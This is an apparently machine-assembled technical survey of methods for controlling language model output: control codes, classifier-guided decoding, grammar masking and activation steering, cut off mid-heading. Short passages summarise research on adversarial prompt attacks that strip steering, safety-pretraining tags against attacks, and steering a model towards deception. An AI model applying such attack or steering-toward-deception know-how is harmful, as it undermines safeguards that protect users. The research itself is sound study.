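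Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, where researchers know the hidden source of every text. Models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when later given a short prompt, but better when given a long one. A model that always receives the source as a label gets less practice at inferring it from a few words.

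In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict the tag where harmful text was likely. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a search procedure keeps several candidate texts during generation and drops those that make the tag a probable next token. Attacks on the finished model succeeded 8.4% of the time instead of 38.8%, but the tag accounts for only part of this reduction, because Maini and colleagues had also filtered and rewritten the training data and added examples of refusals.

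The most ambitious recent attempt is Mancelle-3B, which Castillo, Liu and colleagues trained with 844 labels for meaning (*Steerable by Design*, 2026). The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates another model's internal activations into recognisable features. For each short segment of training text, the labels record some features that are present and some that are absent.

Their reason for a new design starts from what an ordinary model does when nobody supplies a label f:

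p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

The sum runs over all possible labels. The last factor depends on the text so far, so whoever writes that text can change it. For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit make the model more likely to continue in that style. CTRL receives its label directly, but in the same input sequence as the text. Mancelle-3B receives its labels through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter.

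To test this, Castillo and colleagues steered models towards a concept and then searched for extra prompt text that would remove the concept from the reply. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by a plain instruction, kept 26% and 19%.

A fairer comparison uses Pythia, an older model with a similar amount of pretraining, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations. It kept 85% with an instruction in the prompt and 73% with a SteerLM-style list of labels in the prompt. The instruction also steered more strongly than the list and, before any attack, more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Against a second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, the list kept 82% and the instruction 69%. Overall, then, codes in the prompt were no more robust than words. The separate channel made a larger difference, especially when the attacker could optimise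 the prompt's internal representation directly. In that case Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%, while both versions of Pythia fell to between 33% and 42%.

The labelling behind this robustness took 5% to 10% of the computing budget. The share was this low only because the model was trained on the same text nearly ten times. For text used only once, labelling would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run. Mancelle-3B also scored slightly below Pythia on most benchmarks, with 35.0% against 38.6% on a broad test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the repeated text.

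### Codes in current models

Chat models still depend on control codes. Special tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Developers put these role markers in every training conversation, so the model learns to generate an answer after the reply marker.

Some developers have also offered codes to users as settings. NVIDIA released a SteerLM chat model in 2023 that let users set creativity, complexity and verbosity. More recent settings control reasoning. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on responses with and without reasoning, and users can switch between the two with a short command in their message. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, also from 2025, take a reasoning level of low, medium or high from the system prompt. Both families learned in training how to respond to fixed labels, as CTRL did with its ratings.

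Some interface switches work without control codes, though. The conversational mode of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt adds an ordinary sentence to the system prompt. An effort setting in a closed model could use a similar sentence, a control code, or a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, and a user can't tell which. In each case, it is worth measuring what the setting does to the output before relying on it.

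### Choosing between a code and an instruction

A control code is short and can be written only one way, so its effect can't vary with the wording. A developer who needs the same property in millions of texts can test one code thoroughly and then keep using it unchanged.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the codes before training. InstructCTG, for instance, did much worse on unfamiliar styles when the constraints were not expressed in words. Castillo and colleagues narrow this gap with a small model that turns a one-sentence description into a mixture of their 844 labels. The mixtures only roughly matched settings fitted from examples, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but this was much better than the 0.03 scored by picking the labels with the most similar descriptions.

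A model also learns to associate a code with whatever else the labelled texts have in common. In CTRL, a rating of 5.0 produces enthusiastic text, but in the form of an Amazon review. The model learns errors in the labels in the same way. Lu and colleagues point out that the toxicity scorer they used reflects some social biases, and a model trained on its labels would learn those biases as part of what "good" means.

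An instruction works better for the customer notice, because no existing code means "include the phrase 'service credit'" or "end with a question about preparation". A code might be useful if the provider trained its own small model and sent thousands of different notices a day. The provider could label its old notices as calm or alarming, train the model on both, and use the "calm" code to request new ones, with the facts and the word limit still in the prompt. As with an example in a prompt, the model would also copy the usual length of the calm notices, so the provider should label length separately or include calm notices of many lengths.

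## Changing token probabilities during generation

A control code works only if developers included it in the training data, but a program that acts during decoding can control a model that wasn't trained for this. At each step, the program raises some of the model's next-token probabilities, lowers others, and draws the next token from the result. The model doesn't change, so one copy can write a formal letter for one customer and a JSON record for another.

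Bayes' rule gives the right size for each adjustment. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and c the event that the finished text meets the constraint. Then

p(v | s, c) = p(v | s) × p(c | s, v) / p(c | s)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this is the exact rule for conditioning one token at a time. The factor p(c | s, v) is the probability that the model, continuing without constraints after v, would produce a text that complies. The denominator again cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. Computing p(c | s, v) exactly is infeasible, so the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

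### Predicting how a text will end

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to estimate p(c | s, v) directly. The training data contains every possible opening of texts with a known label, such as formal or informal, and each opening carries the label of its full text. The classifier therefore learns to predict a text's label from its opening words. During decoding, FUDGE uses the classifier to score the 200 most probable next tokens, multiplies each token's probability by its score and rescales the results to sum to 1.

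Suppose a model has to write a formal notice and has written "We are" so far. It considers three next tokens, and the classifier estimates the chance that each one leads to a formal notice. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Compliance score | Product | After reweighting | With scores squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| writing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| gonna | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
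| here | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The products add up to 0.46. If the scores are accurate, this is the chance that the model would produce a formal notice without reweighting. Dividing each product by 0.46 gives the reweighted probabilities. "Here" is still the most probable token, because the model gave it a high probability and it often leads to a formal notice.

The last column shows what happens when a developer makes the control stronger by squaring the scores. "Writing" overtakes "here", and "gonna" almost disappears. We can measure the gain and the cost for this one token:

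| | No control | Scores as they are | Scores squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a formal notice if control then stops | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity of the choice under the original model | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Stronger control makes a formal notice more likely, but it also favors tokens that were less likely under the original model. Over a long text, these choices can add up to stiff or odd sentences. With a very high exponent, the program would choose "writing" every time, so the notices would become more alike.

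If the classifier's scores were perfect, there would be no reason to square them, because reweighting at every step would already make every finished text comply and keep the relative probabilities of the texts that do. Real classifiers often give uncertain scores when a text has barely begun. These scores have little effect, and a higher exponent strengthens it. A higher exponent also magnifies mistakes. If the classifier wrongly gives "gonna" a low score in a notice that quotes a customer, squaring the score makes the word even less likely. Yang and Klein left the scores unchanged because changing them departs from Bayes' rule.

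FUDGE predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, rather than checking only the text so far. In one test, it had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but the line would then have been too short. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the tenth syllable. A classifier that judged only the next word would have had no basis for scoring "pretty" higher.

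Yang and Klein also used FUDGE to keep the model GPT-2 on topics such as space or politics. People judged 78% of the passages written with FUDGE to be on topic, compared with 16% for GPT-2 without control, and rated them slightly more fluent (4.30 against 4.11 out of 5). A developer can combine several constraints by multiplying their scores, as long as the constraints are roughly independent. FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will meet a constraint, because the scores are estimates and a suitable token may not be among the 200 it scores.

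### Comparing two opposed predictions

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token, which is slow with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a small guide model fine-tuned on two opposed control codes, such as positive and negative. For any text so far, the guide model gives the probability of every next token under a given code, so two runs, one for each code, are enough to score the whole vocabulary.

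Write c for the code that the user wants and c̄ for its opposite. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | s, v) = p(s, v | c) / ( p(s, v | c) + p(s, v | c̄) )

GeDi then multiplies this score into the probabilities of a larger model:

p_new(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) × p(c | s, v)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of control, and Krause and colleagues used values above 1. They averaged the guide's log-probabilities over the length of the text, which made the control more reliable for texts of different lengths. They also removed tokens with low scores.

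Comparing the two codes cancels out whatever they have in common. Suppose a guide has learned sentiment from film reviews, and the text so far is equally probable under the positive and negative codes. The word "cinematic" is equally common in good and bad reviews, so the guide might give it a probability of 0.02 under each code. Its score is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.5, which is neutral. If "wonderful" has a probability of 0.009 under the positive code and 0.001 under the negative one, its score is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.001) = 0.9. GeDi therefore favours "wonderful" without favouring words about films in general.

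Krause and colleagues tested this by asking for positive continuations of book chapters. When the small model wrote the text itself, annotators thought that 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When the same model only guided GPT-2, the figure was 2%, and the text was also more positive (3.65 against 3.36 out of 5). Guiding GPT-2 this way avoids the problem with CTRL, where a rating of 5.0 produced text that was positive but also took the form of an Amazon review.

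Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use a similar contrast but skip the step of computing a score between 0 and 1. They fine-tune an expert model on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the opposite one. The new probability of each token is

p_new(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) × ( p⁺(v | s) / p⁻(v | s) )^α

where p⁺ comes from the expert, p⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. If the expert finds a token twice as probable as the anti-expert does, and α is 2, the token's probability is multiplied by 4 before rescaling. If the two models agree, it stays the same. To avoid nonsense, Liu and colleagues apply this only to tokens that the original model already considers reasonably likely.

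They used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.128, but perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.41. Most of the reduction in toxicity depended on the contrast. With the non-toxic expert alone, the chance of toxicity was still 0.464 and perplexity was 40.61.

Only the anti-expert needs special data. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training per helper model on one graphics processor were enough to greatly reduce toxicity. When they increased α to control sentiment more strongly, perplexity rose steadily. They chose 3.2 because higher values reduced fluency more and improved sentiment control less.

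### Following a classifier's gradient

An earlier method changes the probabilities indirectly. As a language model reads a text, it stores numbers for each token that it uses in all later predictions. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjust these stored numbers before each new token. Their method, PPLM, has four steps:

1. Run the model and use a small classifier to estimate how likely the text is to have the desired attribute.
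2. Compute the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would raise it fastest.
3. Move the stored numbers a short way in that direction, and repeat from three to ten times.
4. Run the model again with the altered numbers and draw the next token.

If H stands for the stored numbers and ΔH for the total change to them, each repetition makes the update

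ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(c | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, α sets the step size and γ controls how much the method evens out long and short gradients. The classifier can be very simple. For a topic such as science, Dathathri and colleagues listed related words and used their total probability as the estimate.

If nothing holds the process back, the numbers drift to values that please the classifier but produce unnatural text. This is similar to reward hacking, except that it happens during a single response. PPLM therefore adds a KL penalty to the update, and then mixes the altered probabilities with the original ones:

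p_new(v | s) ∝ p_altered(v | s)^0.9 × p(v | s)^0.1

The exponent on the altered probabilities ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95. With an exponent of 0.9, if the update had raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.4, that probability would drop to about 0.22 before rescaling.

On seven topics, people judged 46.9% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, compared with 11.1% for GPT-2 alone. Fluency fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. When PPLM wrote several passages and kept the one that the classifier scored highest, 51.7% of the kept passages were on topic. Choosing passages the same way without changing the stored numbers brought GPT-2 to only 15.8%, because it rarely wrote about the topic by chance.

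The main drawback is slower generation. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM, 0.095 for GeDi and 0.060 for the same GPT-2 model without control. At those speeds, a 110-token notice would take nearly six minutes with PPLM and about ten seconds with GeDi.

The first tests of all four methods used versions of GPT-2, which could not reliably follow instructions. The results therefore don't show that reweighting works better than simply asking a current model. Later tests that compare the two directly are a better guide. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts also need a helper model with the same vocabulary, and PPLM needs access to the model's internal activations.

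### Enforcing an exact format

To control format, developers can replace the classifier with a strict rule. Suppose the internet provider's website needs each notice as a JSON record with a text field and a number for the credit. A schema specifies which fields the record must have and what type of value goes in each. A grammar is a more general set of rules that defines which texts are valid.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to enforce such rules. At every step, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar permits next. The decoding program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the rest:

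p_mask(v | s) = p(v | s) / Z(s) if v is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Z(s) is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose the record has reached the credit field, where only a number may follow. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.1 and "£" a probability of 0.3, Z(s) is 0.7. Masking removes "£" and raises the probability of "2" to 0.86 and of "5" to 0.14.

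Many software tools now offer this, including OpenAI's structured outputs and the open-source library Outlines. It works for constraints that a program can check on an unfinished text. A program can detect a stray bracket in a JSON record as soon as it appears, but whether a notice is calm doesn't depend on any single token. A record can also match its schema and still be false, for example by offering each customer £5 instead of £2.

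A further complication is that token boundaries don't match the grammar's symbols. For example, a model may normally write a closing quotation mark and a comma as one token. If the parser permits only one symbol at a time, the model has to write them as two tokens, a sequence that was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly lower accuracy. Its method, DOMINO, lets the model keep its usual tokens wherever the grammar allows, and saves time by doing much of the work for these checks before generation starts.

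### Valid text with the wrong probabilities

A mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable it is. It replaces p(c | s, v) in the exact rule with 1 whenever the text can still be completed correctly, even if the true value is tiny.

Suppose the model begins with token "a" with probability 0.9 or token "b" with probability 0.1. It would then write a valid text 1% of the time after "a" and every time after "b".

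| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | After masking | Correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. If the program chooses "a", the mask then forces the model to produce one of the rare valid endings. The output is always valid, but nine times out of ten it is a text to which the model assigned a very low probability.

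This could easily happen to the internet provider if its model sorts customers' messages and may answer only "outage" or "repair". Suppose a customer reports a damaged cable outside the house and, without the mask, the model would answer "outdoor cable damage". If "out" is a token, the mask permits it because "outage" begins with it. At the next step "age" is the only permitted token, so the provider's software records an outage. Correct conditioning would usually have produced "repair".

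The distortion can also come from the number of valid endings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, 16 of them starting with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only zeros are allowed after a 0.

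How much this matters depends on the model and the prompt. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that masking changes the model's distribution very little when permitted tokens already have most of the probability. A developer should therefore describe the required format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it. In the experiment with customers' messages, listing the two permitted answers in the prompt would make "outdoor" much less likely before the mask is applied.

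### Repairing the probabilities

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample from the model's distribution correctly conditioned on the grammar. Park and colleagues introduced the term and a method called ASAp in 2024. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the method. ASAp begins like ordinary masking, but it records how much probability led to invalid text in earlier samples and reduces the chance of taking those paths again.

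In the example, ASAp would probably sample "a" first, and 99% of what the model would write next is invalid. ASAp would then lower its estimate for "a" from 1 to 0.01, so "a" would have its correct probability of 0.08 from the next sample onwards. Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp can need thousands of samples before its estimates start to settle. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* instead starts from a complete valid text and repeatedly revises it by keeping the opening and generating a new ending. The result gets closer to the correct distribution with each round, and a developer can stop when time runs out.

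Another repair writes several drafts in parallel and compares them along the way. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, brought this approach to large language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it for generating code. Every draft begins with a weight of 1, and the program repeats three steps:

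1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the weight of each draft by Z(s), the probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that heavy drafts multiply and light ones tend to disappear.

The weights correct the error in the example. Both first tokens are permitted, so Z is 1 and all weights stay at 1. At the second token, Z is 0.01 for drafts that began with "a" and 1 for those that began with "b". With many drafts, the total weights for "a" and "b" approach the ratio of 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 1, which gives "a" the correct probability of about 0.08.

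With only ten drafts, the correction is incomplete. There is a 35% chance that all ten begin with "a", leaving no better draft to select. Overall, the method would return "a" about 39% of the time, much closer to 8% than masking's 90% but still far off.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on turning questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They used ten drafts and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

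| Method | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 53.1% |
| Grammar mask | 55.9% |
| Grammar mask with corrected weights | 59.7% |
| Full method | 62.0% |

The full method also checks whether each column in the query belongs to the table it is supposed to come from. A grammar cannot easily express this, and running the check on every possible next token would take too long. Sequential Monte Carlo runs it only on the existing drafts and multiplies the result into their weights. Developers can therefore add almost any test that works on unfinished text, such as running the first few lines of a program to look for errors.

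Correcting the weights added 3.8 points here. Across the tasks Loula and colleagues tried, the gain from this correction was modest compared with that from extra checks. They suggest that masking distorts code less than it distorts ordinary prose. A developer who already uses a mask may therefore get more from a good test of the content than from a more exact distribution.

According to *TreeCoder* (2025), ASAp, sequential Monte Carlo and repeated revision all reach the correct distribution given enough computation. Sequential Monte Carlo suits graphics processors because the drafts run in parallel, but it takes more memory. More recent work tries to avoid the extra sampling. *The Parser Already Knows* uses information from the parser to correct the bias. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on, but this gives up the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

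### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Developers disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models solved fewer problems when they had to answer in a structured format, and many researchers suspected that masking was the cause. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of the mask from that of the request. They gave models mathematics, science and logic problems with no required format, with a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX) requested in the prompt, and with the same request plus a mask.

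For six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Better decoding can recover at most those 1.6 points, so the research on repairing distributions addresses only the smaller part of the problem in this setting.

Requiring a format may reduce accuracy partly because it shortens the model's reasoning. In 71% of comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot. This happened even though the schemas had a field for reasoning before the field for the answer. Adding such a field is sensible, but it doesn't remove the loss of accuracy.

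*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports an extreme case with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60% when it could reason freely and 51% with its provider's JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. A long JSON schema in the prompt reduced accuracy to 34%. Accuracy fell to 10% when the software forced the model to answer by calling a function, which means filling in a set of named values. The model wrote only the values, without its reasoning.

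Formats can harm prose as well. In a test by Lee and colleagues, five models wrote open-ended texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and an LLM judge rated the quality of the texts. Scores were 4.8 to 15.7 points lower than for plain text. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse.

Masking has improved results in other tests. In the SQL test by Loula and colleagues, a grammar mask raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Raspanti and colleagues in which masking helped models translate sentences into formal logic. The effect probably depends on whether an answer must follow the grammar to be correct. An SQL query with a syntax error is wrong, so a mask that prevents the error improves the result. But a solution to a mathematics problem can be correct without being in JSON, so requiring that format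 adds work without removing any mistakes.

The loss also seems to be disappearing in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when Lee and colleagues requested a format. These are only three models, and their makers don't publish enough about the training to explain the improvement. Even so, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points with an XML mask, though it handled JSON masks well. It often filled the answer field with a remark about solving the problem instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON.

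For models that do lose accuracy, the most reliable remedy is to let them answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a separate request. Compared with a single structured request, using two steps significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened only 2. Hidden reasoning before the answer had a larger average effect (9.2 points versus 6.8), but it significantly worsened 11 combinations and did not help with the writing tasks. *Capacity, Not Format* likewise recovered 87% of GPT-4o-mini's loss by applying the format only after the model had reasoned.

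*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) combines an unrestricted draft with a mask. The model first writes the draft, and the program then generates the structured version with the draft in context. The draft makes the right values more probable before the mask is applied, so the mask changes the probabilities less.

The internet provider can more easily produce its customer notice by asking for plain text, running its usual tests, and having ordinary software put the approved text and the £2 credit into the JSON record. A mask is more useful for sorting customers' messages, where the model has to choose the value of a field. The provider should then test the field names along with the rest of the prompt, because *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* shows that they also act as instructions. A field called "main_problem"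 may produce different answers from one called "category", even if the permitted values are the same.

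## Steering through a model's internal activations

A researcher can change the activations from which a model computes its probabilities, instead of changing the probabilities themselves. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the token's activation at each layer is a list of numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. A change at one layer carries through the later layers and alters the text.

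PPLM also works this way, but it is slow because it calculates a new change before each token. A researcher calculates a steering vector once and reuses it for any request, and adding it takes almost no extra time.

### The basic recipe

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. It records the activation for each prompt at one layer and subtracts one from the other, which should cancel whatever the two prompts share. But any two prompts also differ by accident, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over hundreds of varied pairs. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the calculation, which in slightly different notation is

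s = (1/N) Σ [ a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) ]

a_new = a + λs

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the prompts of pair i, with and without the wanted behaviour, and a(x) is the activation at the last token of x. The vector s is the average over N pairs, and λ sets the strength.

Suppose the internet provider wants a vector for calm writing, and an activation has only two numbers. These values are invented.

| Pair | Calm prompt | Alarming prompt | Difference |
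|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The first number rises by 2 in every pair. The second rises in one pair and falls in another, so the average change is (2, 0). If the model reaches an activation of (1, 3) while writing a notice, adding this change at a strength of 0.5 moves it to (2, 3), and a strength of 1 moves it to (3, 3). A strength of −1 moves it to (−1, 3), which should make the notice more alarming.

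### Where to record, where to push and how hard

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on where its activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept everything else fixed and found that the best vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. Whether the behaviour already appeared in the text mattered less. For the calm notice, this suggests recording activations at the end of the prompt, just before the first word of the reply.

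Researchers usually add a steering vector at a middle layer, but this can fail completely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, describes a check that requires no training. It takes the final step that the model uses to turn its last activation into token probabilities and applies it to the activations of earlier layers. If the right answer already ranks first at some layer, steering there is likely to work. Across 24 concepts, a concept's best score on this check predicted how well Billa could steer it, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for "Paris" at a late layer changed answers from London to Paris, but adding it at the middle layer had no effect.

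Sometimes a small trained network could detect the concept at a layer but the model's own final step could not, and in those cases steering with average differences failed. Billa argues that no steering method can work at a layer where even the trained network detects nothing. These tests covered only one-token answers, so they are a weaker guide to steering a property such as tone.

The steering strength, λ, has to be tuned separately. For a small push, the change in any smooth score is roughly proportional to λ, but the possible error in this approximation grows with λ². *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tests strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. As strength increased, the wanted trait usually grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Vectors made from more examples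 could be applied at higher strengths.

Steering doesn't have to last for the whole response. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout with steering only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. On four models and five tasks, brief steering often kept much of the control and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In one example, steering the last prompt token alone made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. That could simply be because a refusal tends to follow "Sorry", but brief steering also affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through the text already written or through some lasting internal state.

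### Steering against plain instructions

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether steering is good enough for practical use. It compares instructions with six internal methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Four of the methods find a single direction at a layer, by averaging differences or by a related calculation. A fifth shifts the output of 48 attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The sixth, tested only on Gemma, uses features from a sparse autoencoder.

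In the test of output constraints, each vector came from 100 questions, with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". The steered model then answered 200 new questions without the instruction. For comparison, the unsteered model answered the same 200 questions with the instruction in the prompt. A response passed only if it met the constraint and an LLM judge found it coherent and adequate. The table gives the pass rates, using the best internal method for each constraint and model.

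| Constraint | Instruction, all three models | Steering, Qwen | Steering, Llama | Steering, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 88.5–97.5% | 89.5% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Exactly one sentence | 86.0–94.0% | 71.0% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| No commas | 91.0–95.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 63.5% |
| Ends with a question | 89.0–94.0% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 91.5–97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

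Instructions succeeded 89.9% to 95.6% of the time, depending on the model, when averaged over the five constraints, while the best single internal method succeeded 28.0% to 39.3% of the time. Steering did well on the lower-case constraint, and on Gemma it beat the instruction by half a percentage point. No internal method produced the required closing sentence. On Qwen, steering did not raise the share of answers ending in a question above the 16% the model produced without it.

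Timing may explain part of this. Constant steering suits an instruction to write in lower case, which applies to every word, but is less suited to a required closing sentence, which has to appear once, at the end, in exact words. Timing can't explain all of it, though, because the ban on commas also applies throughout and steering did much worse on it.

Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each constraint using the same 200 questions on which they report results, which favoured steering in the comparison. But they tried only three layers per model for the single-direction methods, and the weakest push was half the length of the activation itself. That weakest setting often scored best, so gentler pushes might have scored higher.

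The attention-head method shows how easily a researcher can assume that a signal found in a model's activations can be used to control the model. In Qwen3-8B, probes on 650 of 1,152 heads perfectly distinguished prompts that asked for the closing sentence from prompts that did not, but shifting the activations of some of these heads never produced the sentence. The probes may have detected the wording of the instruction rather than whatever makes the model follow it.

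Cai and colleagues also suggest why an instruction can do more than a vector. Later layers can consult the prompt again, whereas a vector at one layer gives a single push. They divide the effect of a prompt on a target score into two parts:

gain from prompt = gain from the shift at the steered layer + Σ Dₖ

where Dₖ is the further contribution of the prompt at later layer k. A vector can imitate the shift, and may even improve on it, but it can't supply the sum. If the sum is large enough, no vector that is as small as the prompt's own shift can match the prompt. This result covers a push at one token, while the experiments steered throughout the response, so it offers a possible mechanism and not a tested explanation.

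### Where steering matched or beat instructions

Steering did slightly better than instructions in conversations with several turns of tool use, where the model had to call software tools, ask for missing details and recognise when it lacked the right tool. The best steering method completed 63 of 600 conversations on Qwen, compared with 57 with an instruction. The figures were 42 and 28 on Llama, and 7 and 6 on Gemma. All of these success rates are too low for practical use.

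In the safety test, the model had to label a proposed computer command as safe or unsafe. The best steering method was right 48.3% of the time on Qwen and 51.1% on Gemma, compared with 46.9% and 48.9% for an instruction. Steering labelled only four more commands correctly out of 288 on Qwen, and three more out of 133 on Gemma. On Llama, the instruction was more accurate by five percentage points. Labelling every command safe would have been right 65% of the time for Qwen and 86% for Gemma, so none of these classifiers was much use. On Qwen and Gemma, every method labelled every command from a harmful task as unsafe, including harmless commands that only listed files or printed a refusal. Steering's small lead on these two models therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms on ordinary tasks.

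With the best internal method, Qwen also solved 84.3% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 81.4% unsteered and 79.3% with an instruction. None of the internal methods improved Qwen's score on a second set of problems. When the aim was shorter reasoning, instructions cut its length by 30% to 42%, while steering cut it by at most about 3% on Qwen and Gemma. One steering method cut it by 23% on Llama, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%, compared with 47.2% with the instruction.

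Zhu and Zhu found a clearer case for steering. Models often put mathematical answers in a box, and telling them to do so worked well. Telling them to answer in plain text worked less well, probably because it went against this tendency, and steering controlled the format more strongly in that case. Steering also did better than instructions at getting models to refuse harmful requests, while instructions did well at controlling sentiment and politeness.

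### Traits, characters and public figures

The kind of behaviour affects steering as much as the method does. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards fifty behaviours, using either a vector at layer 15 or an instruction to play the part. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
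| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can strengthen a general disposition but cannot supply facts. A model told to answer as Marie Curie can use facts it learned in training about her life and work, whereas a vector may give it little more than a speaking style.

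The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. When they varied the steering strength, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, so the ranking partly depends on the settings. They also steered only at layer 15. Their vectors did poorly on capital letters, although Cai and colleagues steered the same model to write in lower case 82.5% of the time. That study's best lower-case results came at layer 24, which suggests that layer 15 may be too early for this kind of formatting.

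High trait scores also came with less relevant and less coherent responses. Steered responses averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for responses to instructions. These averages cover all trials and may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

### When the differences disagree

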